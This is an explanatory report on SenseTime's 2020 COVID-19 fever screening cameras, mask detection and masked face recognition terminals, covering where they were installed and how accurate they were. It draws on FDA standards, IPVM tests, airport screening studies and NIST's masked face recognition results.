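# SenseTime's COVID-19 products: fever screening and masked face recognition

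## What SenseTime offered in 2020 and where it was installed

SenseTime is a Chinese company that develops computer vision software, which extracts information from photographs and video. In February 2020, a few weeks into the COVID-19 outbreak, it began selling systems that measured people's temperatures from a distance, detected who was not wearing a mask, and let employees enter offices without taking off their masks. Few of the systems did all three, though press coverage often gave the impression that they did.

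Tang Xiao'ou started SenseTime in 2014 with other members of the multimedia laboratory he had founded at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, according to the company's draft prospectus. In its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2021*, SenseTime reported 2020 revenue of 3.45 billion yuan, 848 business customers, and 94 cities using its urban management software.

SenseTime was also under American trade restrictions. On 9 October 2019 the US government added "Sense Time" to its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) covers 28 Chinese organisations, which the bureau tied to human rights abuses against Uighurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Most were police bodies; SenseTime was one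 of eight companies that, in the bureau's judgement, enabled the abuses. SenseTime denies the allegations. The listing limits what SenseTime can buy from the United States but does not forbid anyone, including its customers abroad, to buy from SenseTime.

The products combined four functions in different ways. Temperature measurement uses a thermal camera to read a person's skin temperature, usually at the forehead. In fever screening, staff then give anyone with a high reading a second check, but the process does not diagnose infection. Mask detection determines whether a mask covers a face, without identifying the person. Verification, or one-to-one matching, checks a face against one claimed identity. Identification, or one-to-many matching, searches a database to find out whose face it is.

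SenseTime and its customers often used "verify" for both of the last two. But an employee who arrives at a gate without a card or code hasn't claimed an identity, so the terminal has to search the list of enrolled staff, which is identification even if the list covers only one company's staff.

### The products, February to June 2020

SenseTime first announced the products in a Chinese-language statement on 6 February, which the news site Quartz reported later that month. In public places, thermal cameras would detect people with a raised temperature and send a pop-up alert to the operator, and an added algorithm would spot people without masks. In office buildings, access control software would recognise employees who were wearing masks and turn away anyone who was not. SenseTime wrote that managers would receive "body temperature, mask-wearing status, and employee identity". The access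 control software supplied the employee's identity. According to Quartz, the cameras in public places did not identify people.

On 10 February SenseTime (2020) introduced the public version in English as the Smart AI Epidemic Prevention Platform. It proposed the platform for airports, railway and subway stations and office buildings, and described only one function, finding people with fever in a crowd. Four days later, a fuller release (SenseTime, 2020) added mask detection, a claimed capacity of ten people per second, and a searchable record of past readings. The platform therefore performed two of the four functions. *Detection and prevention of AI*, an undated description of the system, lists its parts as a screening terminal with its software, a thermal camera, and a "black body", a reference object of known temperature for calibrating the camera.

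SenseThunder-E, a thermal detector for entrances, followed on 2 March and was meant for employers and office landlords. SenseTime (2020) presented it at the company's Shanghai headquarters, where it worked with SensePass Pro, a face recognition terminal for door access and attendance. Together they recorded an employee's attendance, checked for a mask and measured forehead temperature in one step, which the company said took under 0.3 seconds. If someone had a fever or no mask, the gate stayed shut and the system alerted staff.

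Visitors who had registered in advance could use the same gates. Unregistered visitors applied for access at the reception desk, using an authentication service called SenseID. This may have been the only place in the building that used verification in the strict sense, but SenseTime did not describe the procedure. The company also installed the public-space platform by the lifts and in shared areas to monitor employees' temperatures inside the building. It did not say whether those readings were linked to employees' names.

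The smaller SenseThunder-E mini reached a wider market. On 8 June SenseTime (2020) announced that the device would screen visitors at the entrance to a walk-through disinfection cabin made by GW Technology, a Hong Kong sanitising company. A visitor stood up to 1.2 metres from the scanner, which read the forehead in less than half a second and kept the gate closed if it detected a possible fever or a missing mask. The visitor then spent 12 to 40 seconds in the cabin. SenseTime said that restaurant chains, cafeterias and schools in Hong Kong were already using the mini on its own, and it made GW Technology its distributor for epidemic products in Hong Kong and Macau. The announcement did not mention using the device to identify visitors.

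In Singapore, the telecommunications company M1 sold the same model with more functions. Its brochure for business customers (M1, 2020) described the mini as a combined thermometer and face recognition terminal that could tie each temperature to "the corresponding profile", recognise a masked face and take attendance. M1 also offered to connect it to SafeEntry, an app used in Singapore for contact tracing. The mini drew its power and data connection from a SensePass terminal over a USB cable. We therefore cannot tell from the product's name alone whether a given installation identified people, because that depended on what the customer connected to the mini and switched on.

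### The installations

SenseTime gave some detail about one site, Terminal 3 Station on Beijing's Airport Express, the subway line to the capital's airport. Passengers could walk through the security checkpoint without stopping for a manual temperature check, while the system measured each person's temperature and showed it on a live monitor. A reading above 37.3°C triggered an alert, and staff then had to screen that passenger further. The operator could also set the system to report passengers without masks. SenseTime's description includes no step in which the checkpoint identified passengers. The company's face-scanning subway fare gate was a separate product, which SenseTime (2020) announced in May for Zhengzhou, Xi'an and Harbin.

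In February 2020, *SenseTime uses AI to fight novel coronavirus outbreak* (Ma, 2020) placed SenseTime equipment at Beijing Capital International Airport. A week later, *Innovations catch attention of both industry experts and lay people alike* (China Daily, 2020) described a man walking past the screening system at the airport's Terminal 3. Both China Daily reports are weak confirmation because they rely on captions to photographs provided to the newspaper, presumably by SenseTime.

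The other two sites in the February release were the Xuhui canteen of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and a community centre in Nanshan District, Shenzhen. SenseTime's *AI 抗疫“以人为本”* (2021), a Chinese-language white paper on the company's pandemic work, lists a fourth site at entrance 5 of Jiashan Road station on the Shanghai Metro. The evidence for these three installations comes only from SenseTime.

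A fifth candidate is doubtful. The OECD's *China uses heat sensing technology and AI to identify feverish people* (2020), an entry in a catalogue of public sector innovation, credits "Shangtang Technology", SenseTime's Chinese name, with a fever screening project in Beijing's Haidian District. But SenseTime's competitor Megvii had announced a fever screening project there on 7 February, in *Using AI to combat the novel coronavirus outbreak* (2020). Both companies may have worked in Haidian, or whoever submitted the entry may have confused them.

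The evidence from Seoul is much better because it comes from the customer. LG CNS, the information technology arm of the South Korean conglomerate LG, announced on 11 February that it had put face recognition terminals on 26 gates at its headquarters. As Buaeri reported in *"My Face is My ID" LG CNS Introduces Facial Recognition Access Service*, the company enrolled employees, with their consent, by uploading the ID photographs it already held, and the gates then recognised them from up to two metres away, with or without masks. LG CNS had developed the system with SenseTime and planned further products with it, so its praise deserves some scepticism, but its statement that it installed the terminals at its own headquarters is hard to doubt.

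LG CNS first promoted the Seoul gates as a convenience that let employees walk through without stopping. Biometric Update's *LG CNS collaborates with SenseTime on biometric entry service unaffected by masks* describes them as a replacement for ID cards. Six weeks later, on 26 March, the company set some of the gates to open only for employees who wore a mask properly, not on the chin, and whose temperature was below 37.3°C, according to Lee's *LG CNS "Only Employees Wearing Masks Allowed Through with AI Function"*. SenseTime confirmed the arrangement a week after that. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Firm SenseTime, South Korea's LG CNS Join to Fight Virus* (2020) reports its statement that SensePass and SensePass Pro served the 26 entrances and that SenseThunder was in use in the building.

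In Hong Kong, SenseTime named none of the restaurants or schools. Two senior government officials contributed inscriptions for the June ceremony, which confirms the launch but is little evidence of the number of customers. GW Technology named sites for its disinfection cabin, including Hong Kong International Airport and places in the Philippines. But it launched the cabin in March, before the agreement to fit SenseTime's scanner, so those sites do not count as SenseTime installations.

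The evidence for the access terminals is firmer. Hong Kong's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD) runs a portal that matches government needs with new technology. EMSD's *Facial Recognition Technology for Access Control System* records a trial of SenseTime's face recognition at the turnstiles of the department's headquarters, beginning in 2020. EMSD's *Facial Recognition System for Building Access Control* summarizes a trial at the same headquarters without naming the supplier. EMSD wrote there that staff took part voluntarily and that the purpose was to speed up the flow of people at peak hours. Fever screening was not part of the stated purpose.

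The clearest count of thermal devices comes from Japan. On 12 August 2020, the telecommunications company SoftBank, its subsidiary Japan Computer Vision and Juntendo University in Tokyo announced the delivery of eight SenseThunder-Mini units to the university's main campus. SoftBank's *AI温度検知ソリューションを順天堂大学へ納入* (2020) credits the subsidiary with developing the product and does not mention SenseTime. However, the name and specifications match SenseTime's mini, and Biometric Update's *Japan Computer Vision Corp* describes the subsidiary as a supplier of SenseTime's face recognition for payments. The three partners stated that the installation would collect no personal information or image data. If so, Juntendo's units did not identify people, unlike the configuration in M1's brochure.

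### How far the products spread, and for how long

In mid-February 2020 SenseTime told Quartz that its fever detection system was in use in three public places. This matches the release of 14 February, which listed one station, one canteen and one community centre. By 8 June Shang Hailong, the managing director of SenseTime Hong Kong, referred to thermal products in "a number of countries and markets". In the white paper, printed in September 2021, SenseTime described much wider use in subway stations, airports, campuses and offices in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and other cities, with about ten million temperature readings a day, and exports to more than ten countries or regions.

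The daily figure is difficult to assess because SenseTime gave neither the number of devices nor its method of counting. If 20,000 people used a station entrance each day and the camera read each of them once, ten million readings would take 500 such entrances. SenseTime has named only a handful of sites, but it may have had hundreds of unlisted ones by then, or it may have counted repeated readings of the same person.

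The export claim is better supported, at least in part. Evidence from customers or resellers supports four of the places SenseTime listed: South Korea, Japan, Hong Kong and Singapore. For Singapore, however, M1's brochure shows only an offer, not an installation. SenseTime is the only source for Malaysia and for Abu Dhabi, which SenseTime (2022) later named among the cities it had helped with epidemic control.

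Fortune (2021) reported that provincial and local governments across China relied on cameras from SenseTime and its rivals to read temperatures, check for masks and verify the identity of people with covered faces. This supports the idea that such cameras were widely used, but the report covers several companies at once and does not separate the three tasks, so it does not show how many of the cameras were SenseTime's or how many of those identified anyone. SenseTime's accounts do not help much either, because they divide its 2021 revenue among four segments (business, city, consumer and automotive), none of which isolates the thermal products. Tender notices and contracts would be better evidence.

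The product line lasted until at least the spring of 2022 and gained functions over time. In April 2021 SenseTime installed a "five-in-one" system at its own Shanghai offices, then at public buildings in the city's Changning District, including a nursing home and a marriage registry. The system checked temperature, masks, identity, vaccination status and the health code that Chinese residents had to show in public places. Its successor, SenseThunder-Air, came out in March 2022 and could also look up test results. SenseTime said it had put the devices at the entrances of markets, shopping malls and office buildings in Changning. KrASIA's *The multifaceted applications of SenseTime’s AI algorithms* reports that a SenseTime system introduced in May 2022 controlled access and measured temperatures at a temporary hospital in Lingang, on the edge of Shanghai.

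It is unclear whether SenseTime still sells thermal detectors in 2026. DYXnet's *Contactless AI Temperature Screening*, a Hong Kong reseller's offer of the mini, was still online in April 2025, and EMSD's *Thermal Camera Solution*, an entry for SenseThunder on the Hong Kong government portal, was still online in April 2026. Product pages can stay up for years after sales end, so neither shows that anyone is still buying. The face recognition terminals seem to have lasted longer at EMSD's headquarters, where the department dates its turnstile trial "2020 to Present".

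## Fever screening by thermal camera: how it works and what it misses

How much SenseTime's thermal cameras could help against an epidemic depends on whether they measure skin temperature correctly, whether skin temperature indicates fever, and whether fever indicates infection. A camera could measure skin temperature perfectly and still miss most infected people who walk past it.

### From skin to alert

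Every object gives off infrared radiation, and warmer objects give off more. A thermal camera measures this radiation and converts it into a temperature for each pixel. The calculation also depends on the air temperature and the skin's emissivity, which is how well skin radiates compared with an ideal radiator (about 0.98).

Most thermal cameras are not accurate enough on their own for medical use. *Statistical Study on Human Temperature Measurement by Infrared Thermography* gives the standard accuracy of the common types as ±2°C, while measuring body temperature requires about ±0.1°C. Their readings also drift over time. Many fever screening systems therefore keep a black body at a known temperature in the camera's view. If the black body is at 37.0°C but the camera reads 37.4°C, the software subtracts 0.4°C from all other readings in the image.

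The system next has to find the face. According to *Graph–Tabular Latent Fusion for Non-Contact Body Temperature Prediction from Thermal Facial Landmarks*, a typical system films the same scene with an ordinary colour camera, detects the face in the colour image, and maps its position onto the thermal image. *Detection and prevention of AI* describes SenseTime's system as also combining infrared and visible-light images.

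SenseTime said it added face detection because thermal cameras have low resolution, so a distant face covers only a few pixels, and because masks, glasses and hats hide part of the face. A camera that only looked for the hottest spot in view could also raise an alarm over a cup of coffee, an example from EMSD's listing for SenseThunder. Once the software locates the face, it can measure only the forehead, which a mask leaves bare. SenseTime said the SenseThunder-E mini scanned the forehead and took the hottest point.

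The temperature reading doesn't depend on knowing whose face it is, so it works just as well on a stranger. Face detection looks for features that faces have in common and returns the face's position in the picture. Recognition also needs a numerical description of the particular face and a stored set of descriptions to compare it with. A terminal may do both detection and recognition.

The software then has to correct the reading, because the forehead is cooler than the inside of the body. *Infrared Thermography for Measuring Elevated Body Temperature* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a clinical study led by scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), found that people with an oral temperature of about 37°C had about 34.5°C at the centre of the forehead. The simplest correction adds a constant, here 2.5°C. SenseTime's alert threshold of 37.3°C only makes sense after some such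 correction, since adding 2.5°C to an actual forehead temperature of 37.3°C gives a body temperature of almost 40°C.

If the corrected figure is above the threshold, the system alerts staff, who take a second measurement, as at the Beijing subway checkpoint.

### What SenseTime claimed

SenseTime claimed an accuracy of ±0.3°C for the Smart AI Epidemic Prevention Platform, even at ten people per second, and ±0.4°C for the mini.

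SenseTime did not describe its test method in either release, including how many people it had measured, in what conditions, or against which thermometer. It is also unclear whether ±0.3°C applies to the skin reading or to the corrected estimate of body temperature, which is harder to get right, and whether it covers every reading or only most.

Even if the claim is true, the result can go either way for anyone whose true temperature is between about 37.0°C and 37.6°C. A person at 37.5°C can be measured at 37.2°C and pass, while someone at 37.1°C can be measured at 37.4°C and set off the alert. With the mini's ±0.4°C and the same threshold, the range would widen to between 36.9°C and 37.7°C. This range includes mild fevers and the temperatures of many healthy people.

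### Measuring the skin

The international standard for these devices is IEC 80601-2-59, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It defines a screening thermograph as a camera together with a reference source, and tests it on a calibration source, an object whose temperature the laboratory already knows. FDA's *Method for Evaluating Laboratory Accuracy of Infrared Thermographs* (2023) sets out the central requirement, which in simplified notation is:

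|T(camera) − T(source)| + u ≤ 0.5°C

The first term is the camera's error. The second, u, is the combined uncertainty from drift, short-term instability, unevenness across the picture, the reference source and several smaller factors. The laboratory calculates u by squaring the separate uncertainties, adding the squares and taking the square root of the sum. A camera with an error of 0.3°C and an uncertainty of 0.15°C passes because the total is 0.45°C. With an uncertainty of 0.25°C, the total would be 0.55°C and the camera would fail. The device must meet the limit at five or more temperatures between 34°C and 39°C. Although SenseTime's ±0.3°C is a smaller figure than the standard's limit, we can't tell whether it is stricter without knowing whether it includes the uncertainty.

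The same FDA document calls for at least 240 by 180 pixels on the subject's face, which is hard to reconcile with screening ten people at once. Ten such faces would need 432,000 pixels, and the sharper of the two cameras in Wang and colleagues' study had about 328,000 in total. SenseTime's releases do not give its camera's resolution. SenseTime wrote that the system screened the ten people "simultaneously", though each could fill more of the picture if they passed one after another.

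American regulators advised against using thermal cameras to screen several people at once. FDA's *Enforcement Policy for Telethermographic Systems* (2020) let companies sell the cameras for fever screening during the emergency without the usual clearance, to relieve a shortage of thermometers. But it recommended that the systems meet the IEC standard or an equivalent and include an accurate black body, and that users measure one person at a time and confirm high readings by another method. In March 2021, FDA's *Improper Use of Thermal Imaging Devices* (2021) stated that nobody had shown the systems to be accurate on several people at once and that they "should not be used for 'mass temperature screening.'" The room should be at 20–24°C and free of draughts and strong light, and people should take off hats and glasses and give their skin time to adjust after coming indoors.

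These recommendations are not binding in Beijing or Hong Kong, and SenseTime was not among the four sellers of thermal cameras to which FDA sent warning letters. But the physical effects behind the recommendations, such as draughts cooling the skin, are the same in any country. A checkpoint where passengers keep walking, some of them wearing hats, lacks most of the conditions under which the cameras perform well.

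According to *Detection and prevention of AI*, SenseTime's algorithm also reduced the system's dependence on the black body, for places where staff could not set one up. *Clinical evaluation of fever-screening thermography* (Zhou et al., 2020) found that a black body made only a moderate difference in a room with a fairly steady temperature. Zhou and colleagues expected it to matter more where temperatures change quickly, which is the case at most station entrances.

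The best independent evidence on the products of 2020 comes from staff at IPVM, a subscription-funded publication that tests surveillance equipment. In *Globally deployed COVID-19 fever screening devices using infrared thermographs*, Healy, Segal and colleagues (2021) tested seven new devices, none of them SenseTime's. They printed a face on paper, cut a hole in the forehead and put a heated black body behind it. They raised the black body's temperature from 35°C to 40°C in steps of 0.25°C and compared each device with two that the FDA had cleared.

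The cleared thermal camera stayed within 0.15°C of the true temperature. All seven new devices skewed their readings towards normal, overstating low temperatures and understating high ones. A terminal from the Chinese manufacturer TVT, with a stated accuracy of ±0.3°C, never showed more than 37.8°C, even with the target at 40°C. One from Bems stayed between 36.5°C and 36.8°C throughout, so it would not have flagged anyone with a fever. The two bullet cameras, from Hikvision and Dahua, did better but still understated high temperatures.

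IPVM's test was limited because it used only one unit of each model and a flat paper face instead of a person. However, an ordinary correction from skin to body temperature does not explain the results, because it would have raised the high readings. The study cannot show that SenseTime's devices are faulty, but it does show that a specified accuracy of ±0.3°C means little without a test to support it. *Detection and prevention of AI* credits the system's accuracy partly to a "human temperature smoothing model". This may only mean that the software averages out sensor noise, but it could also mean that the software shifts readings towards a typical human value, which is the fault IPVM found in other devices.

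### From warm skin to fever

An accurate skin reading can still be misleading, because skin temperature varies with the weather, exercise, age and the time of day. The study by Wang and colleagues measured how much this matters in more than 1,000 people at a university health centre in Maryland between 2016 and 2018, using two thermal cameras that largely met the IEC standard. Each person first waited indoors for at least 15 minutes, and the team used an oral thermometer to measure their true temperature. About 11% had a temperature above 37.5°C.

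The result depended heavily on which part of the face the researchers used. These are among the best figures for one of the cameras, after correction:

| Part of the face | Fevers caught | People without fever correctly passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Centre of the forehead | 67% | 82% |
| Hottest point of the forehead | 67% | 87% |
| Area around the inner corner of the eye | 89% | 87% |
| Hottest point of the whole face | 88% | 89% |

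Other ways of correcting the forehead readings caught up to 74% of fevers but raised more false alarms. The inner corner of the eye gives more accurate readings because an artery from inside the head supplies it with blood, while the forehead is more exposed to moving air. Using the forehead therefore made SenseTime's screening less accurate. The company probably chose it for practical reasons, since people in a crowd keep their glasses on, but measuring the hottest point of the whole face would also have excluded the coffee cup.

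Other studies report somewhat better results. A meta-analysis that Healy and colleagues cite found that thermal cameras detected about 82% of fevers and correctly cleared 92% of people without a fever.

The handheld infrared thermometers that staff often use for the second check may be worse at detecting fever than the camera. Wang and colleagues report that, of six models used on the same people in Maryland, the best detected 70% of fevers and the worst 3%. The second check can therefore wrongly clear a person whom the camera correctly flagged. In 2020 the FDA accepted these thermometers for confirmation, but in 2021 it advised using a digital thermometer under the tongue, under the arm or in the ear.

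### From fever to infection

Many people with COVID-19 have no fever when they pass a camera. Some never develop one, and others are still in the incubation period, the days between infection and the first symptoms.

In early February 2020, just as SenseTime was announcing its products, Quilty, Clifford and colleagues estimated how many infected travellers thermal screening would miss. Their paper, *Effectiveness of airport screening at detecting travellers infected with novel coronavirus (2019-nCoV)*, simulated 100 infected travellers on a 12-hour journey, screened before departure and again on arrival. They assumed that scanners caught 86% of people with symptoms, that 17% of infected people never had symptoms, and that the incubation period averaged 5.2 days. Screening caught 44 of the 100 at departure and another nine on arrival, while 46 got through (95% confidence interval 36 to 58).

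These were early guesses. The 17% came from a single family in which one of six infected members had no symptoms. But the model's main point does not depend on the exact figure, because even a perfect scanner would miss infected people who have not yet developed a fever.

Later observations were mostly worse. *Assessment of fever screening at airports in detecting domestic passengers* (Takayama, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studied Naha Airport in Okinawa, Japan, which suited the study because almost everyone reaches the island by air and the prefecture recorded patients' travel histories. Between May 2020 and March 2021 the cameras screened 2,971,198 arriving passengers and flagged 572. Four refused a second check, and ten of the other 568 had a temperature of 37.5°C or more. In that period the prefecture recorded 122 infected people who had travelled from elsewhere. Testing was voluntary, so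 nobody established whether the ten feverish passengers had COVID-19, but even if they all did, screening caught at most 8.2% of infected travellers. Some of the 122 may have caught the virus after landing, which would make this figure too low, but other infected arrivals surely never took a test, which would make it too high.

*Effectiveness of Point of Entry Health Screening Measures among Travelers* (Kakulu, Kimaro and Mpolya, 2024) is the most recent review of COVID-19 screening at borders and covers 43 documents. Detection rates ranged from 2% to 77.9% in observational studies and from 8.8% to 99.6% in models. These ranges are almost too wide to use, and they mix temperature checks with questionnaires, laboratory tests and quarantine. The highest figure comes from a model of repeated testing with 21 days of quarantine. In one observational study, screening found no cases among 165,882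 travellers, while the ordinary disease surveillance programme found 49. The reviewers judged the studies too different to combine into one estimate and concluded that screening may help together with other measures such as rapid tests.

*Prevalence of fever and its associated risk factors*, a study at a hospital in Ghana, found that even among COVID-19 inpatients, only 21.6% had a fever. *Performance of COVID-19 associated symptoms and temperature checking as a screening tool* found that a non-contact thermometer with a cut-off of 37.8°C would have detected only 4.8% of infected patients.

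Suppose that 10,000 passengers pass a camera and ten of them are infected. Five of the ten have a fever, the system catches 80% of fevers, and it raises a false alarm for 1% of everyone else. It flags four infected people and about 100 others, so about one alert in 26 is for someone with the virus. The other six infected people get through. One has a fever that the system missed, but even a perfect camera would miss the other five because they have no fever.

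Most of these assumptions favour the system. If two of the ten had a fever, closer to the Ghanaian figure, the system would find one or two infected people. The false alarm rate is harder to estimate. If the Maryland result for the hottest point of the forehead applied, 13% of passengers without a fever, or about 1,300 people, would set off an alert. But patients at a health centre are more likely than air travellers to be close to the threshold, and at Naha the cameras flagged only 0.02% of arrivals. An operator can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the system would then miss more fevers.

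### The case for screening anyway

The strongest argument for thermal cameras is that they save labour. If a manual check takes ten seconds, checking all 10,000 passengers takes almost 28 hours of staff time, while checking only the 104 whom the camera flags takes 17 minutes. Staff also spend less time close to people who may be infectious, and passengers do not have to queue together, which was a large part of SenseTime's argument for the platform. The FDA's *Non-contact Temperature Assessment Devices During the COVID-19 Pandemic* lists speed and a possible reduction in the spread of infection among the benefits, though it refers to checks on individuals.

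Inexpensive fever screening can be worthwhile even if it misses most cases, as long as nobody treats a pass as proof of health. In one model reviewed by Kakulu and colleagues, screening for symptoms at departure and arrival, together with information for travellers, could delay a local outbreak by eight days, which is useful time for a hospital. Takayama and colleagues suggest that cameras may also discourage people with a fever from travelling. Counting alerts would not capture that benefit, and their study could not measure it.

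Thermal images might also hold more information than a fever alarm uses. In *Potential of using facial thermal imaging in patient triage of flu-like syndrome*, a study of 136 patients, only 16% of the infected had a fever on admission to hospital, but most of the facial temperatures were higher in infected patients than in the others. A cut-off of 35.9°C at the eye correctly identified 72% of the infected patients and 86% of the others. The result is promising, but the study was small and the cut-off applies to the eye region, which SenseTime's forehead reading leaves out.

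## Detecting a mask and recognising the person who wears it

Many of SenseTime's entrance systems also checked for a mask, and some of them identified the person wearing it. Both functions begin by finding the face in the picture. A mask detector then only sorts faces into covered and uncovered, while masked face recognition has to tell each wearer apart from everyone else on the list, using only what the mask leaves visible.

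### Mask detection

Detecting a mask is easier than recognising the person who wears it, partly because the training pictures are easier to find. For the Wuhan University paper *Masked Face Recognition Dataset and Application*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) collected 24,771 pictures of masked faces to train a detector. For recognition they needed pictures of the same person with and without a mask, and they found only 5,000 masked pictures, of 525 public figures. They reported that the Chinese technology companies Tencent, Baidu and Jingdong had all passed 99% accuracy in mask detection, so SenseTime's claim of over 99% was ordinary for early 2020.

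The claim is plausible but vague. In its February 2020 release, SenseTime called the figure both a "success rate" and an "accuracy rate". In its 2021 white paper, the company called it a detection rate for people wearing masks improperly. These are different measures. Suppose 1,000 passengers enter a station and five have no mask. A system that never raised an alert would be 99.5% accurate, while one that raised an alert for everybody would have a detection rate of 100%. To judge a mask detector, we need both the share of unmasked people it catches and the share of masked people it wrongly flags. SenseTime published no false alarm rate. If the rate were 1%, staff would get about two false alerts for every real one.

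A mask under the nose or on the chin makes the task harder because the detector needs a third category for masks worn wrongly. *A Comprehensive Survey of Masked Faces* (Mahmoud, Kasem and Kang, 2024) describes a private collection made for this purpose, with four selfies from each of 75,247 people: one without a mask, one with the mask worn properly and two with it worn wrongly. It is unclear whether SenseTime's 99% figure covers such cases.

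### From a face to a template

Face recognition software compares faces numerically. *The Effect of Wearing a Mask on Face Recognition Performance* (Damer, Grebe and colleagues, 2020) describes how two well-known academic systems, ArcFace and SphereFace, do this. The software first crops the face and aligns it to a standard position. A neural network then converts the picture into a list of 512 numbers, called a template. Training adjusts the network so that two pictures of one person give similar templates and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones.

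When an employee enrols, the system stores a template. When the employee arrives at the gate, the system computes a new template, measures how far it is from the stored one, and turns the distance into a similarity score. It accepts the match if the score reaches a threshold, T. Two kinds of error follow:

False non-match rate = share of same-person comparisons that score below T

False match rate = share of different-person comparisons that score T or higher

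Raising the threshold T reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so one error rate means little without the other. Any system can accept 99% of its users if the operator sets T low enough, but it will then also accept more strangers.

A mask hides the mouth, the chin and most of the nose. To measure the effect, Damer and colleagues asked 24 people to film themselves on webcams at home on three days, with and without a mask. With ArcFace, the average similarity score between a person's enrolment photograph and a newer picture of them fell from 0.67 to 0.51 when the newer picture showed a mask. The average score for two different people stayed at 0.42, so the gap between the two averages shrank from 0.25 to 0.09.

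The number of errors this caused depended on the system. With thresholds that allowed at most one false match in 1,000, ArcFace wrongly rejected about 5% of masked comparisons and SphereFace 50%, while a commercial product from the Lithuanian company Neurotechnology rejected only 0.3%. Without masks, all three rejected less than 0.3%. These rates leave out the 3–5% of masked pictures in which the software could not find a usable face. The study had only 24 volunteers, so the good commercial result is weak evidence, but the drop in scores appeared in all three systems.

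SenseTime told Quartz that its office system read "eyes, eyebrows and parts of the nasal bridge". The South China Morning Post's *Wearing a mask won’t stop facial recognition anymore* reports that, according to SenseTime, the algorithm was designed to read 240 key points around the eyes, mouth and nose and could make a match using only the visible ones. Amarjot Singh, a Stanford researcher who had worked on recognising disguised faces, told the newspaper that such a match was possible but "would be less accurate".

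### How developers adapted

The most direct remedy is to train the network on masked faces. Since real pairs of masked and unmasked pictures were scarce, developers drew masks onto photographs they already had. The Wuhan team made 500,000 such pictures of 10,000 people. *MaskOut* (2021) proposes replacing the part of the face below the nose with a randomly chosen mask during training, so that the network must rely on the features above it. A team at the University of Bradford had earlier used a similar method, deleting parts of its training photographs, according to Schneier on Security's *Facial Recognition for People Wearing Masks* (2020).

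Another approach keeps two templates for each person, one of the whole face and one of the area around the eyes. A mask detector first checks the new picture. The system then compares whole faces if there is no mask, or only the eye regions if there is one, which has the advantage of keeping the mask out of the comparison. Mask detection is a step within recognition here, which may be one reason people confuse the two.

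Mahmoud and colleagues also describe methods that generate a picture of the hidden part of the face and then run ordinary recognition on the result. This can help an older system that expects a full face, but the software guesses the mouth and chin from the visible part, so the picture adds no evidence about who the person is.

SenseTime did not disclose in its releases which of these methods it used.

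### The 85% and 99% claims

Two figures for SenseTime's masked face recognition circulated in early 2020, and they are hard to reconcile.

The lower figure appears in the Wuhan paper, where Wang and colleagues wrote that SenseTime had reported a pass rate of 85% when a person exposed half of the nose. They cited a February 2020 article on a Chinese trade website. SenseTime's own releases of February and March 2020 do not contain the figure. On 6 February the company promised only "high accuracy", and its March announcement of the Shanghai office system gave a speed but no recognition rate. The 85% figure is therefore second-hand, but it seems unlikely to have been invented, because it is unflattering and comes with a specific condition.

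The higher figure comes from LG CNS, SenseTime's customer and partner in Seoul. On 11 February 2020 an LG CNS official told Aju Daily that the gates could recognise people despite masks, glasses, make-up and awkward angles, and that "accuracy exceeds 99 percent". But the official made an exception for faces that were "heavily covered or changed", which might well include faces behind a large mask. It is also unclear whether the 99% applied to people in masks or to everyone who used the gates, most of whom may have had uncovered faces when the company measured it. The 0.3 seconds has no bearing on accuracy. Buaeri reported it as the time between recognising the face and deciding whether to open the gate.

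| Claim | Who made it | Stated condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 85% pass rate | SenseTime, according to Wang and colleagues | Half of the nose exposed |
| Over 99% accuracy | LG CNS | Face not "heavily covered or changed" |
| 95% accuracy | Wang and colleagues, for their own system | None |

None of these claims comes with a false match rate, so we can't tell how strict the systems were. Damer and colleagues criticised the Wuhan paper for not specifying the test data, algorithm or baseline behind its 95%. Figures for other companies were just as unclear. Wang and colleagues credited the Beijing company Hanwang (also known as Hanvon) with about 85%, while Biometric Update's *Hanvon develops facial recognition that works with masks to combat coronavirus* reports the company's own figure of about 95%.

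Hong Kong's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD), a government customer, tested SenseTime's terminals and rated their performance as "good" on both false non-matches and false matches. But its public listing gives no error rates and does not mention masks.

### What NIST measured

The best independent evidence comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has long tested face recognition software from companies around the world. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) tested 152 algorithms on 6.2 million photographs. About one million were good portraits from applications for immigration benefits, and the rest were webcam pictures of travellers entering the United States. The team digitally added masks to the webcam pictures, varying the colour, the shape and how much of the nose they covered.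 Each algorithm then had to decide whether a masked traveller matched a given unmasked portrait, a task called verification.

The team set each algorithm's threshold to produce one false match in 100,000 on unmasked pictures. It then kept that threshold and counted the genuine matches the algorithm missed when the traveller wore a mask.

One of the algorithms was sensetime-003, which SenseTime had submitted on 4 June 2019, eight months before it announced its pandemic products. The results below assume that 1,000 employees each make one attempt at a gate with the same error rates.

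| Mask on the new picture | False non-match rate | Employees refused out of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.45% | About 5 |
| Light blue, wide, below the nose | 1.85% | About 19 |
| Light blue, round, medium coverage | 3.65% | About 37 |
| Light blue, wide, medium coverage | 5.44% | About 54 |
| Light blue, wide, high coverage | 9.12% | About 91 |
| Black, wide, high coverage | 12.30% | 123 |

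An ordinary wide mask thus made refusals by sensetime-003 twelve times as common, which was a good result by the standards of the time. The same mask multiplied refusals by almost 28 for the median pre-pandemic algorithm. Sensetime-003 had the eleventh-lowest error rate of all the algorithms tested with the mask. The best algorithm, from the Chinese company Deepglint, missed 2.4% of matches. Many algorithms that did well on uncovered faces missed between 10% and 40% with masks.

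Ngan and colleagues do not know why black and red masks caused more errors for many algorithms than light blue and white ones. The effect of coverage is easier to explain, since a higher mask hides more of the nose. They tested masks worn below the nose because an operator could ask people to pull their masks down briefly. Lee reported that the LG CNS gates that enforced mask wearing in Seoul stayed shut if the mask covered only the mouth. This rule made recognition harder because people could not lower their masks.

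A second attempt may not help much, because if the algorithm cannot handle a particular person's mask, that person will fail again, probably every morning. If errors were random instead, only about three of the 54 employees would fail twice.

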